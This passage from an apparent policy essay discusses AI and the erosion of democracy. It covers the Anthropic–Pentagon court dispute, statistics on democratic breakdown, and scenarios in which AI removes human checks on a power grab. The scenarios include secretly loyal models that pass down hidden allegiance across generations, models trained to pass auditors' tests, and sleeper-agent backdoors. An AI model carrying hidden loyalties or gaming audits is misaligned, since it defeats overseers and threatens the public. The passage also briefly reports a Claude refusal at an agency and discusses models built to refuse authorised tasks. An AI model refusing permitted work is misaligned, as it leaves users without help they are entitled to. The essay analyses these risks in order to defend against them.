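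The rulings differ mainly because the statutes have different requirements. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority accepted Lin's view that section 3252 requires a hostile motive, and did not dispute that Anthropic had none. But the majority held that the 2018 act requires only a reasonable fear that the product will fail, whatever the supplier's motive. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, would have required malice under both statutes.

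The majority also gave the government more benefit of the doubt about the facts. It relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency. Lin described what appears to be the same episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, as a problem with the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and said Anthropic had worked promptly to fix it.

ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the appeals court's ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude and bar contractors from using it on Pentagon work. The ruling doesn't ban Anthropic from the rest of the government. The article also reports that the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the court had completely validated the department's position, and that Anthropic said it respectfully disagreed.

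On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, warning that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broad legal question (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The designation under the 2018 act remains in effect for now.

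The courts would probably be slow but of some use against a president who tried to seize power, provided the government obeyed them. Judge Lin's first order came within a month and stopped the widest measures, including the boycott. The appeals court then let the Pentagon keep a narrower exclusion, which requires it to show only a reasonable fear.

### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's main argument appeals to democracy. Voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, and Hegseth said that unelected technology executives should not have a veto over military operations. Michael claimed that Anthropic had offered to allow exceptions to its rules if officials phoned for permission in real time, which would be dangerous during a battle. The Pentagon also denied wanting the forbidden uses. WFMD, an American radio station, quotes Parnell as saying in February that the department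 had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement.

Amodei agreed that the military, not companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He argued that a manufacturer knows which uses of its product are unsafe and may decline to sell it for them. He also had a political reason. In a January essay that Lin's order quotes, he called for a hard line against AI abuses within democracies.

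The clause matters even if both sides reject mass surveillance, because a contract that permits every lawful use leaves the limits to statutes and to the officials who interpret them. In a self-coup, those officials would answer to the leader who was breaking the law. A limit in the contract does not depend on their interpretation, though it gives a private company influence that nobody voted for. Congress could address that objection by writing both of Anthropic's limits into law, where no president could change them alone.

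Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon was a weak barrier because Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the terms. Refusals that a developer trains into a model are harder to ignore than contract terms. The Pentagon feared that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the department considered authorised, and the D.C. Circuit's majority found that fear reasonable. A model designed this way could also obstruct a usurper's illegal orders.

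Competition weakened Anthropic's position further. Hegseth told the company that he had many other suppliers who had never raised the same concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. If one company refuses to supply a government, the government can still get frontier AI as long as rivals will sell it something almost as good.

The philosopher Seth Lazar and the former White House adviser Alex Pascal argue in *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* (2024) that a company's board can't represent all the people whose lives AGI would change. They think the public should decide whether anyone builds AGI at all. Their argument doesn't favour the Pentagon either, since a defence secretary's contract terms are not a public decision about AGI.

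### The accord, the Force and the evaluators

On 29 September 2026, four days after the appeals court's ruling, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding". The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that ignored it would risk embarrassment and the president's anger, but no penalty under the accord.

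Gizmodo reported that on 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". A president can't create new legal powers over companies by making an appointment, so the Force could compel a company only through powers that agencies already have or new ones from Congress. It could still apply informal pressure, and after the Anthropic dispute companies have reason to take that seriously.

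The companies have also made voluntary promises. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and he committed Anthropic to this whether or not others followed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it, according to the news agency ANI. Both companies can withdraw their pledges, which do not bind competitors.

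Evaluators inside a company could notice an executive secretly using a powerful model for personal ends, which an annual audit might miss. But the evaluators would do little to restrain a president, because they would have no authority over how the government used a model after delivery. The accord has the same gap, since its controls and audits apply to the companies.

### One government project or several private ones

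The government could also bring all frontier development into one project under its direct control. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended acquiring AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Security is one of the better reasons for such a project. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that, without the government's help, companies may be unable to stop determined foreign states from stealing model weights.

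A single project would remove most of the obstacles that the Pentagon met in 2026. No independent supplier could refuse a contract, sue for retaliation or criticise the government in the press, and no competing laboratory would have staff who could recognise an abuse and know how to counter it. But the project would also come under public law. Congress could control its budget and question its leaders more easily than it can a private company's, and a chief executive could no longer direct the most powerful systems for private ends.

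Moving AI development into a single project could make refusing the government more effective but also harder. When several companies build the AI, any of them can refuse, but the government can buy from another. In a single project, a refusal by the technical staff might stop the work, because nobody else would have the system. But the staff would be government employees or contractors under secrecy rules, and the project's leaders could dismiss them one at a time.

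Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't say whether the United States should centralise AGI development. She proposes seven safety features in case it does:

- Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after each set increase in computation, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous capability. Staff could dissent through a protected channel, with a representative to keep them anonymous.
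- Both staff and leaders could call an emergency pause. At fixed checkpoints, work would continue only if the developers had made a positive case that it was safe.
- A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could approve or reject the training of new models and the expansion of their permissions.
- Internal auditors would examine how the project managed risk, and a separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe.
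- A geopolitics division would follow rival programmes and plan for crises, including theft of the weights, military threats and power grabs from within.
- Another team would develop ways to verify an international agreement to limit AI.
- A research plan would restrict how far AI systems could take over the project's own research, with limits that the board approved.

For urgent reports, she suggests copying CRITIC, a system that American intelligence agencies have used since 1959 to send warnings to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour.

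Most of these features address AI that behaves dangerously, and they would help less against a president who misused AI that worked as intended. Urgent warnings would go to the project's leaders, including people in the executive branch, so in a self-coup the staff could be reporting an abuse to the people responsible for it. The board is more promising because its authority would come from Congress. But if the president could dismiss its members, he could replace them with people who would approve whatever he wanted. Congress would need to protect the members from dismissal and let the board report to it directly.

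Lazar and Pascal suggest a less drastic arrangement, in which a public developer works alongside the private companies. It would build AI in the public interest without depending on investors, but it would need far more money than existing schemes such as the federal National AI Research Resource. The government would then have its own expertise, and the private companies could still refuse its requests.

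## How likely an established democracy is to break down

A president's powers over AI companies become much more dangerous once he no longer answers to voters, courts or Congress. A complete breakdown seems unlikely in a country like the United States, which is far richer than any democracy that has collapsed without a foreign invasion. But a democracy can weaken badly without collapsing, and by one widely used measure the United States did so in 2025. Bengio's warning probably applies to such weakening too.

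### How democracies end

El Salvador shows how an elected government can dismantle a democracy step by step. President Nayib Bukele's party used its majority in Congress to replace the Supreme Court's judges. Bukele won a second term in 2024 even though the constitution banned immediate re-election, and a year later Congress abolished presidential term limits. The V-Dem Institute now classes the country as an autocracy. Backsliding of this kind can also be fast. Between 2019 and 2021, El Salvador's rating fell at a speed that the institute rarely sees except after military coups.

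Tunisia's democracy broke down faster, through a self-coup by President Kais Saïed in 2021. He later held elections, but most parties boycotted them. In Niger the army overthrew the elected government in 2023, and the ruling officers have since suppressed the opposition and postponed elections. Bolivia's breakdown began with a contested succession. Its 2019 election produced no valid result, the army forced President Evo Morales to resign, and voters chose a new president after a year of instability.

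Emergency rule usually speeds up a decline that has already begun. On 30 March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Hungary's parliament let Prime Minister Viktor Orbán rule by decree with no end date, according to V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding*. By then Hungarian democracy had been declining for ten years.

In *Is democracy in danger?*, the political scientist Daniel Treisman (2021) compared how often democracies have ended in different ways. He counted a breakdown as a coup if soldiers or police helped to remove an elected government by force or threat. He attributed a breakdown to the incumbent if an elected leader destroyed democracy himself, usually by abolishing or rigging elections. He had no separate categories for emergency rule or contested successions. Some cases were hard to classify. In 1951, for example, Panama's president dissolved parliament and set aside the constitution,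 and the army then overthrew him. Treisman attributed that breakdown to the president because he had acted first.

| Database | Coup | Elected incumbent | War or invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polity, from the early 1800s | 44% | 49% | 8% |
| Lexical Index, from the early 1800s | 51% | 39% | 10% |
| Freedom House, from 1972 | 23% | 76% | 1% |

The databases define democracy differently. Polity rates political competition and limits on the executive, while the Lexical Index records whether a country holds competitive elections in which nearly all adults can vote. Freedom House, an American organisation, rates political rights and civil liberties, and Treisman counted any fall from its "free" category as a breakdown. Elected leaders now end more democracies than soldiers do, mainly because coups have become much rarer. Where AI is concerned, a takeover by an elected leader is more worrying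 than a coup, because the leader already holds the government's powers.

Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found in *Autocratization by Decree* (2020) that a democracy was 75% more likely to erode during a state of emergency. A 4% risk in a normal year, for example, would become 7% in an emergency. The estimate depends on how they did the analysis, since an earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the increase at 59%. The link also doesn't prove that emergencies cause the decline. The earlier version compares emergencies to a fever, which can be a symptom of a serious illness rather than its cause.

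*Unconstitutional States of Emergency* identifies only 115 of 853 emergency declarations as unlawful, so a court that checked only whether declarations were legal would let most of them stand.

### How wealth and age protect a democracy

*Modernization* (Przeworski and Limongi, 1997) tracked 135 countries between 1950 and 1990 and measured how often democracies broke down at each level of income. In countries with incomes below $1,000 a person, in 1985 prices, 12.5% of democracies broke down each year. The rate fell to 5.7% between $1,000 and $2,000, and to 1.9% between $4,000 and $5,000. The richest democracy to break down was Argentina, where income per person was $6,055 in 1975. Democracies richer than that survived for a combined 736 years, including 252 years in which their economies did badly. Income in the United States was about $18,000 a person in 1990.

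Przeworski and Limongi suggest an explanation for why democracies survive more often in rich countries, though they admit that it is hard to prove. Rival groups can either accept election results, which give each of them some share of the national income, or fight for a dictatorship that would give the winner all of it. Extra money matters less to people who already have plenty, so the winner gains less in a rich country. A rich country also takes longer to rebuild what the fighting destroys.

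The claim that democracy is "impregnable" in rich countries went too far. The threshold for "rich" was the income of Argentina, the richest democracy that had failed, so the number of failures above it had to be zero. Even if rich democracies had faced a yearly risk of 0.4%, the chance of seeing no failures in 736 country-years would have been about 5%. Democracies have since failed above that threshold. By Freedom House's and V-Dem's definitions, Hungary stopped being a democracy in 2018 with an income of about $26,000 a person, well above Argentina's level even after adjusting for inflation.

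Treisman used a much longer record to estimate the risk for each country. His statistical models predict the yearly chance of breakdown from a country's income, economic growth, years as a democracy, past breakdowns and other features. In the model based on Polity's data, a country with twice the income has about a third less risk. Using the latest data he had, he estimated the yearly risk for the United States at 0.04% by Polity's definition, 0.07% by V-Dem's, 0.6% by Freedom House's and close to zero by the Lexical Index's. These estimates come from a 2021 draft, but Treisman (2023), in *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?*, again concluded that the probability is extremely low.

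Treisman found that no democracy had failed when its estimated risk was as low as America's was in 2018. The closest case was Greece in 1949, when its risk was about five times as high. Apart from countries under foreign occupation, the oldest democracy to fail by any of the measures was Greece in 1915, after 52 years. To test the models, he used data up to 2017 to list the 20 electoral democracies and the 20 liberal democracies most at risk. The lists included four of the seven electoral democracies that failed in 2019 and 2020 and all four of the liberal democracies that lost that status, though they also contained many false alarms.

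The models estimate a low risk even for well-known collapses. The estimate is about 5% for Germany in 1932, the year before Hitler took power, and 11% for Chile in 1972, the year before its coup. A low estimate can therefore be a fair summary of the historical record and still fail to predict an imminent breakdown in a particular country.

It is also unclear how much wealth itself protects a democracy. Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues argue in *Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis* that historical differences between countries made some of them both rich and democratic. Once they control for those differences, the evidence that income sustains democracy disappears. This is less reassuring than Treisman's result for a country that is getting richer, but America's own history may still protect its democracy.

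Treisman's models leave out political polarisation because he could not find a reliable worldwide measure of it. *The Crisis of American Democracy in Historical Context* (Lieberman and Mettler, 2023) names four threats to democracy: polarisation, conflict over who belongs in the political community, high and rising economic inequality, and growing executive power. Treisman tested inequality and found no link with breakdown. Falling public support for democracy also did not predict decline in liberal democracies, though it did in weaker ones. In Poland, Hungary and the United States, support tended to rise as the quality of democracy fell, so polls of that support would give Americans little warning of decline.

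### The American ratings in 2026

V-Dem asks researchers who know a country well, typically five or more for each question, to score specific features of its politics, then combines their answers into indices from 0 to 1. Its Liberal Democracy Index covers elections, civil liberties and the limits that courts and legislatures place on the executive. In a statement on its 2026 data, V-Dem's steering committee reports that the American score fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, ranking the country 51st of 179. The 2025 estimate has a range of 0.51 to 0.62, all of it well below the 2024 score.

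No other country's score fell even half as much that year. V-Dem has more than 25,000 yearly scores going back to 1789, and a country's score fell further in one year in only 36 cases. The largest fall was in the Netherlands in 1940, when Germany invaded.

The United States fell from 0.84 to 0.74 on a separate index, which covers elections and the freedoms they depend on, such as free speech. V-Dem scores the conduct of elections only in election years, so its 2025 ratings use the scores for 2024, and the congressional elections of November 2026 can affect only later ratings. Treisman cites research showing that most yes-or-no measures of democracy have a cutoff equivalent to about 0.40 on this index. The United States would have to fall about another 0.34 to reach that cutoff, more than three times its drop so far.

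The decline was mostly in the checks on the president. The V-Dem Institute reports that its measure of how far Congress constrains him fell by a third in a year, to its lowest point in over a century. The scores for voting rights and freedom of association changed little or not at all. Americans could therefore still vote a president out, but he faced weaker supervision while in office. Many remedies for misuse of AI by the executive, such as a law limiting military surveillance or an independent board for a government AI project, need a Congress willing to act.

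### Whether the ratings exaggerate

The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng doubt that democracy has declined as much as expert ratings suggest. In *Psychological Biases and Democratic Anxiety* (2024), a comment on their work, Treisman agrees that objective evidence shows a much smaller decline than many people believe. For example, leaders around the world have not become better at entrenching themselves in power. *Global Challenges to Democracy* describes the concern that expert raters gradually change their standards, so the same behaviour could get a lower score now than 20 years ago.

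V-Dem asks five experts, which protects it against one eccentric judge, but a mood that all five share can still bias its ratings. Classifications can also be open to dispute. Polity stopped counting the United States as a democracy in 2020, and Treisman objected that this contradicted Polity's own rules and earlier practice.

How far democracy appears to have declined also depends on how researchers average the scores. V-Dem's steering committee says that most countries are about as democratic as they were in 2015. The V-Dem Institute's annual report says that democracy for the average person is back to its 1978 level. Both rely on the same data, but the report gives more weight to countries with large populations, and several of those have become less democratic.

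None of this easily explains the American result. A worldwide change in experts' standards would have lowered scores in many countries, yet V-Dem found that most scores barely moved in 2025. Experts on the United States might have become gloomier than experts elsewhere, but some evidence does not depend on their judgement. In the Anthropic case, a federal judge found that the government had punished the company for criticising it. She also blocked much of the punishment, which suggests that the courts were still working.

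Objective measures have weaknesses too. A count of how often leaders lose elections, for example, would miss a president who ignored Congress between elections. Treisman and V-Dem also disagree less than it seems, because his low estimates are for complete breakdown, while V-Dem has recorded erosion in the quality of American democracy. *The Global Democratic Decline Revisited*, from Stanford's Europe Center, reports that Treisman told a seminar in 2023 that such erosion was still quite plausible.

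### How often democracies recover

In *Why Democracies Survive* (2022), Brownlee and Miao examined evidence from 1920 to 2019 and found that democracies survived backsliding more often than they broke down. They argue that rich economies sustain competition between parties, and that once established, this competition is hard for even determined demagogues to stop.

In Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency that can erode democracy*, Lührmann and Rooney say that most periods of decline end in democratic breakdown. Both claims can be true if Lührmann and Rooney count only larger declines. Wealth may also explain part of the difference, because poor democracies fail more often and lower the average survival rate for all countries.

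The V-Dem Institute calls it a *U-turn* when a country's level of democracy starts to recover within five years of the end of a decline, however long the decline lasted. Ten U-turns were under way in 2025, nine of them in countries that were democracies when their decline began. Brazil, Botswana, Guatemala, Lesotho and Poland began to recover before democracy broke down. Democracy broke down in the other four. Bolivia, Mauritius and Zambia restored it, although Zambia has since ceased to be a democracy again, and Benin has not restored it. Because these cases include only countries that started to recover, they don't show what share of declining democracies recover.

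Countries that began to decline soon after becoming more democratic have a much worse record. Of the twenty that are declining now, fourteen were democracies at some point in the process, and only four still are. The United States has far older institutions than these countries, so its democracy is probably more likely to survive.

Many of the recoveries began with an election. Voters removed the governing parties in Poland in 2023 and in Botswana and Mauritius in 2024. In Guatemala the opposition candidate won in 2023 and took office despite many attempts to overturn the result. It is therefore encouraging that American elections have so far held up better than the checks on the president.

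Recovery can still take a long time. Poland's democracy declined for eight years and has not yet returned to its 2015 level. Eight years is about twice the time since OpenAI released ChatGPT, so a leader who controlled frontier AI for that long would have several generations of new systems to use before he faced removal.

### The risk over several years

A small yearly risk adds up. If the chance of breakdown is *p* each year, the chance of at least one breakdown in *T* years is

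1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*.

The chance of getting through one year without a breakdown is (1 − *p*), and raising this to the power *T* gives the chance of getting through all *T* years.

| Yearly risk | Over 10 years | Over 20 years | Over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04% (Treisman, using Polity) | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 9.5% | 14.0% |
| 0.6% (Treisman, using Freedom House) | 5.8% | 11.3% | 16.5% |
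| 2% | 18.3% | 33.2% | 45.5% |

A yearly risk of 2% would be high for a rich country, because it is close to the 2.4% average that Przeworski and Limongi found for all democracies, rich and poor, between 1950 and 1990.

For Bengio's argument, *T* is the number of years one country keeps its lead. If China caught up after two years, even a yearly risk of 2% would add up to only about 4%. If the leader used its advantage to stop every rival, *T* would have no obvious limit, and a yearly risk that looked negligible would become serious over a century.

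The formula assumes that the risk is the same every year, but a country in decline probably faces a higher risk than before. Suppose the yearly risk is 5% during a four-year crisis and 0.5% for the following six years. The ten-year risk is then 21%, and most of it comes from the crisis.

Uncertainty about *p* raises the total in a similar way. Someone who thinks the yearly risk is 80% likely to be 0.5% and 20% likely to be 5% should put the ten-year risk at about 12%. Most of that comes from the 5% case, so the dispute over how to read the 2025 ratings matters more than the difference between Treisman's lower estimates.

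### Why past rates may mislead

No country in these records led the world in a technology like advanced AI. Treisman cautions that his forecasts can hold only if the forces that shaped the past keep working the same way, and AI could change several of them.

Przeworski and Limongi argue that a rich democracy is safe partly because a would-be dictator has little to gain. Control of frontier AI could make the gain far larger, since it might bring power over other countries as well as a greater share of one country's income. The country's existing wealth would do little to make that gain less appealing. Treisman argues that development helps democracy partly because educated, well-connected citizens can watch their leaders and resist a power grab. That protection would weaken if AI let a leader do without many of those citizens' cooperation.

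AI could also make democracy safer by speeding up economic growth. In Treisman's Polity model, each extra percentage point of growth is associated with about an 8% lower yearly risk of breakdown. Przeworski and Limongi likewise found that democracies growing faster than 5% a year broke down slightly less often than slower-growing ones. But these results come from economies in which growth usually raised the demand for workers. They may not apply if machines replace workers on a large scale and the gains go to a few companies.

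Treisman's estimates also cover only countries that fall below the threshold for democracy, but a president could misuse AI without going that far. He might only need to keep Congress and the courts from interfering for some months, as leaders have done in countries that still held real elections. This kind of failure is more common than complete breakdown, so the yearly risk that matters for Bengio's argument is probably higher than Treisman's estimates, though nobody has measured by how much.

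## How AI could remove the checks that stop a power grab

A leader who wants to break the law needs the help of soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. If AI could do their work, their refusal would matter much less.

### South Korea's night of martial law

When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024, he sent soldiers and police to the National Assembly and to election offices. South Korea's constitution requires the president to end martial law if a majority of the Assembly's members demand it, so Yoon's plan depended on keeping them from voting. AP's *South Korea’s Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* reports that lawmakers broke through a blockade of heavily armed soldiers and police and voted to repeal martial law. Yoon's cabinet had to lift it hours after it began.

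The troops had the weapons to prevent the vote, but the blockade they formed with police did not hold. South Korea's Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office in April 2025, said the Assembly could act so quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their orders only passively.

The courts have since given future officers a personal reason to hesitate. *South Korean court hands life sentence to ex-president Yoon* (Connor, 2026) reports that judges found Yoon guilty of leading an insurrection. His former prime minister received 23 years, eight more than the special counsel had requested, according to JURIST's *Former South Korea PM sentenced to 23 years*. Asia Business Daily reports a ruling that following orders did not excuse commanders who blocked the Assembly if they recognised, even implicitly, that the orders amounted to insurrection. An AI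 system has no career or liberty to lose, so the threat of prison would not deter it.

Some of Yoon's guards were more obedient. AP reports that, weeks after his impeachment, he used the presidential security forces to illegally resist arrest.

Hesitation matters because soldiers watch each other. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain why. Soldiers don't want to fight their own side, so they join whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore seize a radio station, announce that the generals support them and hope that nobody contradicts them. A tenth of an army can succeed this way if the rest privately object but each unit believes the others have joined the coup.

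A plot that needs many people can fail if any one of them refuses. Suppose it needs 20 officers and each would obey with 90% probability, whatever the others did. The chance that all 20 obey is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If 20 copies of an AI model that was also 90% likely to obey replaced them, and the copies always made the same decision, the chance would be 90%. Real officers influence one another, so 12% is probably too low for humans, but copies of a model are likely to be much more alike than people are. This similarity could also protect a democracy, since if a model reliably refused unlawful orders, all its copies would refuse them.

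### An AI workforce loyal to one leader

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They mean systems that outperform the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, hacking and strategic planning. One danger is *singular loyalty*, in which an AI workforce openly obeys one leader.

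Such a workforce would take away other people's power to refuse. If soldiers wouldn't fire on protesters, the leader could send robots. If officials resigned rather than run a surveillance programme, AI systems could run it instead. Strikes would lose much of their force too. Davidson told AXRP that a military government in Ghana faced such widespread discontent that it handed power back to a more democratic one. A regime that could automate the work of its discontented citizens would be under less pressure to give up power.

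Forethought doesn't expect developers to build such loyalty by default, because armed forces and governments would face pressure to make their systems follow the law. But a president is often the formal head of the armed forces and can argue that military AI should obey him. In one Forethought scenario, an army rushes to buy robot soldiers because of tension with a rival power. Developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which takes priority when the two conflict. In another, a popular president orders AI systems with minimal legal checks for the whole executive branch, and the courts allow it.

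The president might not have to break the law to do this. Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and strongly opposed to breaking the law, but that current law might allow a robot army programmed simply to obey the commander-in-chief. He thinks such an army would violate the Constitution's evident purpose of limiting the president's control over the military. But the framers did not foresee robot soldiers, and a court that read the text literally might find nothing that prohibits them.

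Some of what this scenario requires already exists. Military AI systems follow instructions, and Forethought points out that human operators are responsible for keeping them within the law. But no army in 2026 has robots that can replace its soldiers, and Anthropic's chief executive considers even Claude too unreliable to kill autonomously. AI agents can already do some of a ministry's office work, so civil servants may lose their power to obstruct a leader before soldiers do.

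### AI that refuses unlawful orders

One remedy is to design AI systems to refuse to break the law, as some of the people they replace would. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose this for AI agents, which they define as systems that can do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. According to an earlier essay, *Law-Following AI 1*, such a system would obey the law as if it were a person, whether or not its user wanted it to. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, want the government to verify that an agent obeys the law before giving it any official power.

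Most laws apply to people and organisations, not software. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) describes a proposal by O'Keefe's group to give AI agents legal duties without the full rights of legal persons. Developers would still have to make the agents fulfil those duties, and a system that follows the law in every test may behave differently once it is in use. The proposal's supporters are themselves cautious. In *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) call it a "plausibly desirable" form of technology.

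Making AI systems obey the law would not be enough, because a leader can do a lot of damage legally. He can change the law through a loyal legislature, as Nayib Bukele did in El Salvador. Forethought adds that some of the most dangerous acts, such as building a hidden loyalty into an AI system, may not be illegal and so need their own rules. A leader could also use AI to write a legal justification that persuades military AI systems to help him.

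Military AI that only refuses to join a coup may not be enough to stop one. Davidson told the AXRP podcast that a leader could seize power if a tenth of the military AI fought for him and the rest was built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. But AI built to stop a suspected coup would need authority to fight on its own judgement, which few governments would want to grant.

Forethought also recommends dividing command, so that nobody controls enough military AI to stage a coup. Human officers could each command a small group of machines, or large operations could need approval from several officials, and perhaps a judge could veto them. More speculatively, it suggests forbidding autonomous weapons to fire on citizens at home, so that only human soldiers could put down an insurrection. Every extra approval would slow the army in a war, which gives the president an argument for dropping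 the requirement. He could also appoint loyal people as the officials whose approval he needs.

### Who decides what is lawful

An AI system that obeys the law needs someone to tell it what the law is, and the two sides in a constitutional crisis often disagree about that. South Korea's President Yoon claimed that he declared martial law only as a warning. Verfassungsblog (2026) notes that the Constitutional Court rejected this claim because warning citizens is not a legitimate reason to declare martial law. But the court ruled four months after troops reached the National Assembly, and an AI system would have had to decide that night whether the declaration was lawful.

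Forethought considers three ways to handle unclear cases and finds a danger in each:

- The AI could follow the intentions of whoever wrote its rules. Those people could then have purposes that nobody else can find in the text, and powerful systems would carry them out.
- It could follow the ruling it expects from a court or committee. The judges could then stage a coup themselves. If a supreme court claimed the powers of the president and the legislature today, the army would probably ignore it, but AI systems trained to defer completely would not.
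- It could rely on its own reading of the law. Someone might then find a loophole that no author of the law had anticipated.

Davidson suggested on the AXRP podcast that the AI could predict how the judges would rule if they were reasonable and acting in good faith. This would protect against a court full of the president's allies, but would also give the AI's developers influence over what counts as good faith. Forethought is most confident in recommending that systems be tested on as many strange and controversial cases as possible before anyone depends on them.

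An AI system could judge some orders more easily than others. A system in Seoul wouldn't have needed to know Yoon's motives to flag an order to keep members of the Assembly out as suspect, because the constitution lets the Assembly end martial law. Rules that protect legislative meetings, vote counting and the enforcement of court orders would be easier to test than a general instruction to respect the constitution, though a careful usurper would try to avoid breaking them.

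Filan raised the opposite worry, that AI could enforce the law too well. The American colonies broke away from Britain illegally, and an automated British army that followed the law might have stopped them. Davidson agreed that this was a serious problem. If California tried to secede with wide public support today, soldiers and politicians would have to decide how to respond. If the army were automated, its developers would already have made that decision, perhaps without realizing it.

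### Hidden loyalties

A *secret loyalty* is a hidden disposition, built into an AI system, to serve a particular person or group. A president might not need one, since he can openly demand that government systems obey him. The head of an AI company has no such authority over the army, so he would have to hide what he was doing.

At present, a chief executive who wanted to seize power would need help from employees, any of whom might expose him. Forethought describes how he could use AI to avoid this risk. In its scenario, he first replaces his engineers with AI systems that obey him. He orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation does the same to the next. Eventually the military buys weapons that these systems helped to design. By then, most of the people who could have exposed the plot have gone. Military inspectors may find nothing either, because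 the systems began practising for their tests long before the weapons were ordered.

This assumes AI that can do AI research without human colleagues and can hide a purpose from people looking for it. AI agents now do much of the programming at leading companies, but human researchers still work alongside them. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that behave well until they detect a signal, such as a particular date. Davidson told AXRP that this work mostly illustrates how an AI might go wrong by itself. It doesn't show how well a determined person could hide a loyalty from expert auditors. In 2025 he thought AI personalities were still too haphazard for anyone to hide a loyalty successfully. Owners can already use cruder methods, and Davidson accused Elon Musk of openly changing the chatbot Grok's instructions to make it promote political views Musk liked.

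Forethought recommends that outside auditors search models for hidden loyalties. They would need access to the model's internals, its training data, the training code and the history of changes to that code. Even then, a company with a large lead might know how to hide a loyalty in ways the auditors couldn't detect. If the auditors used the company's own AI, that AI might have a hidden loyalty too. Davidson adds that if the staff who train a model could read the auditors' tests, they could teach the model to pass them, which is a reason to keep the two teams apart.

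A company could also take a digital fingerprint of each finished model, so that anyone could later check whether the weights had changed. This would expose tampering done after the fingerprint was taken, but not before. Davidson therefore suggested depositing a copy of the weights in a secure place, where future auditors could examine it with better tools. A plotter could not then destroy the evidence and would have to worry that someone might find it in five years' time, though he would worry less if he expected to be in power by then.

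Governments can also buy critical systems from several suppliers, but whether this reduces the risk of a coup depends on how they combine the systems. Suppose each of two suppliers independently has a 10% chance of delivering secretly loyal systems. If each equips half the army, and either half could stage a coup alone, the risk rises from 10% to 19%, because one compromised supplier is enough. If robots can act only when both suppliers' systems approve, the risk falls to 1%, or less if the two are loyal to different people. Davidson told AXRP that one company's AI might control a robot while another's could shut it down, and that the two could audit each other.

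An enemy who took over the second system could use its shutdown power to disable the army. The suppliers must also be independent in practice. Forethought warns that if several weapons manufacturers use one developer's AI to design their products, that developer could compromise them all.

### Sole access to the most capable systems

Politicians, judges and journalists can often resist a leader because their advisers and lawyers are about as good as the leader's. *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that this rough equality would disappear if a few people had far better AI than everyone else. They could use it to outmanoeuvre their opponents, hack into military systems or develop weapons in secret without employing scientists who might object.

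Forethought expects access to the most advanced models to narrow, both between companies and inside them. The cost of training a leading model was rising about 2.5-fold a year, which favours the richest developers. Companies also use new models internally for months before releasing them. That delay would matter far more if AI did the research. Davidson estimated a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI research is fully automated, better software alone would bring as much progress as the previous three years. A president or chief executive might then cite security as a reason to share the newest system with only a few aides.

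Exclusive access already exists in a limited form, as with Anthropic's Mythos. Current AI probably comes closest to what the argument requires in hacking, although the simulated networks AISI used for testing had no active defenders. AI's skill at political strategy is harder to judge. Davidson told AXRP that he expected that skill to develop later than coding or mathematics, because a developer can check a program at once but may wait years to learn whether a political plan worked.

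The remedy is to share access, but sharing a dangerous capability widely would help terrorists and foreign enemies too. Forethought therefore treats each kind of capability differently:

| Capability | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Strategy and general intellectual work | The public where possible; otherwise company staff and boards, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |
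| AI research | Company employees and auditors |
| Hacking | First the defenders of critical systems, under close monitoring |
| Weapons research | A restricted group, with several government bodies overseeing it |

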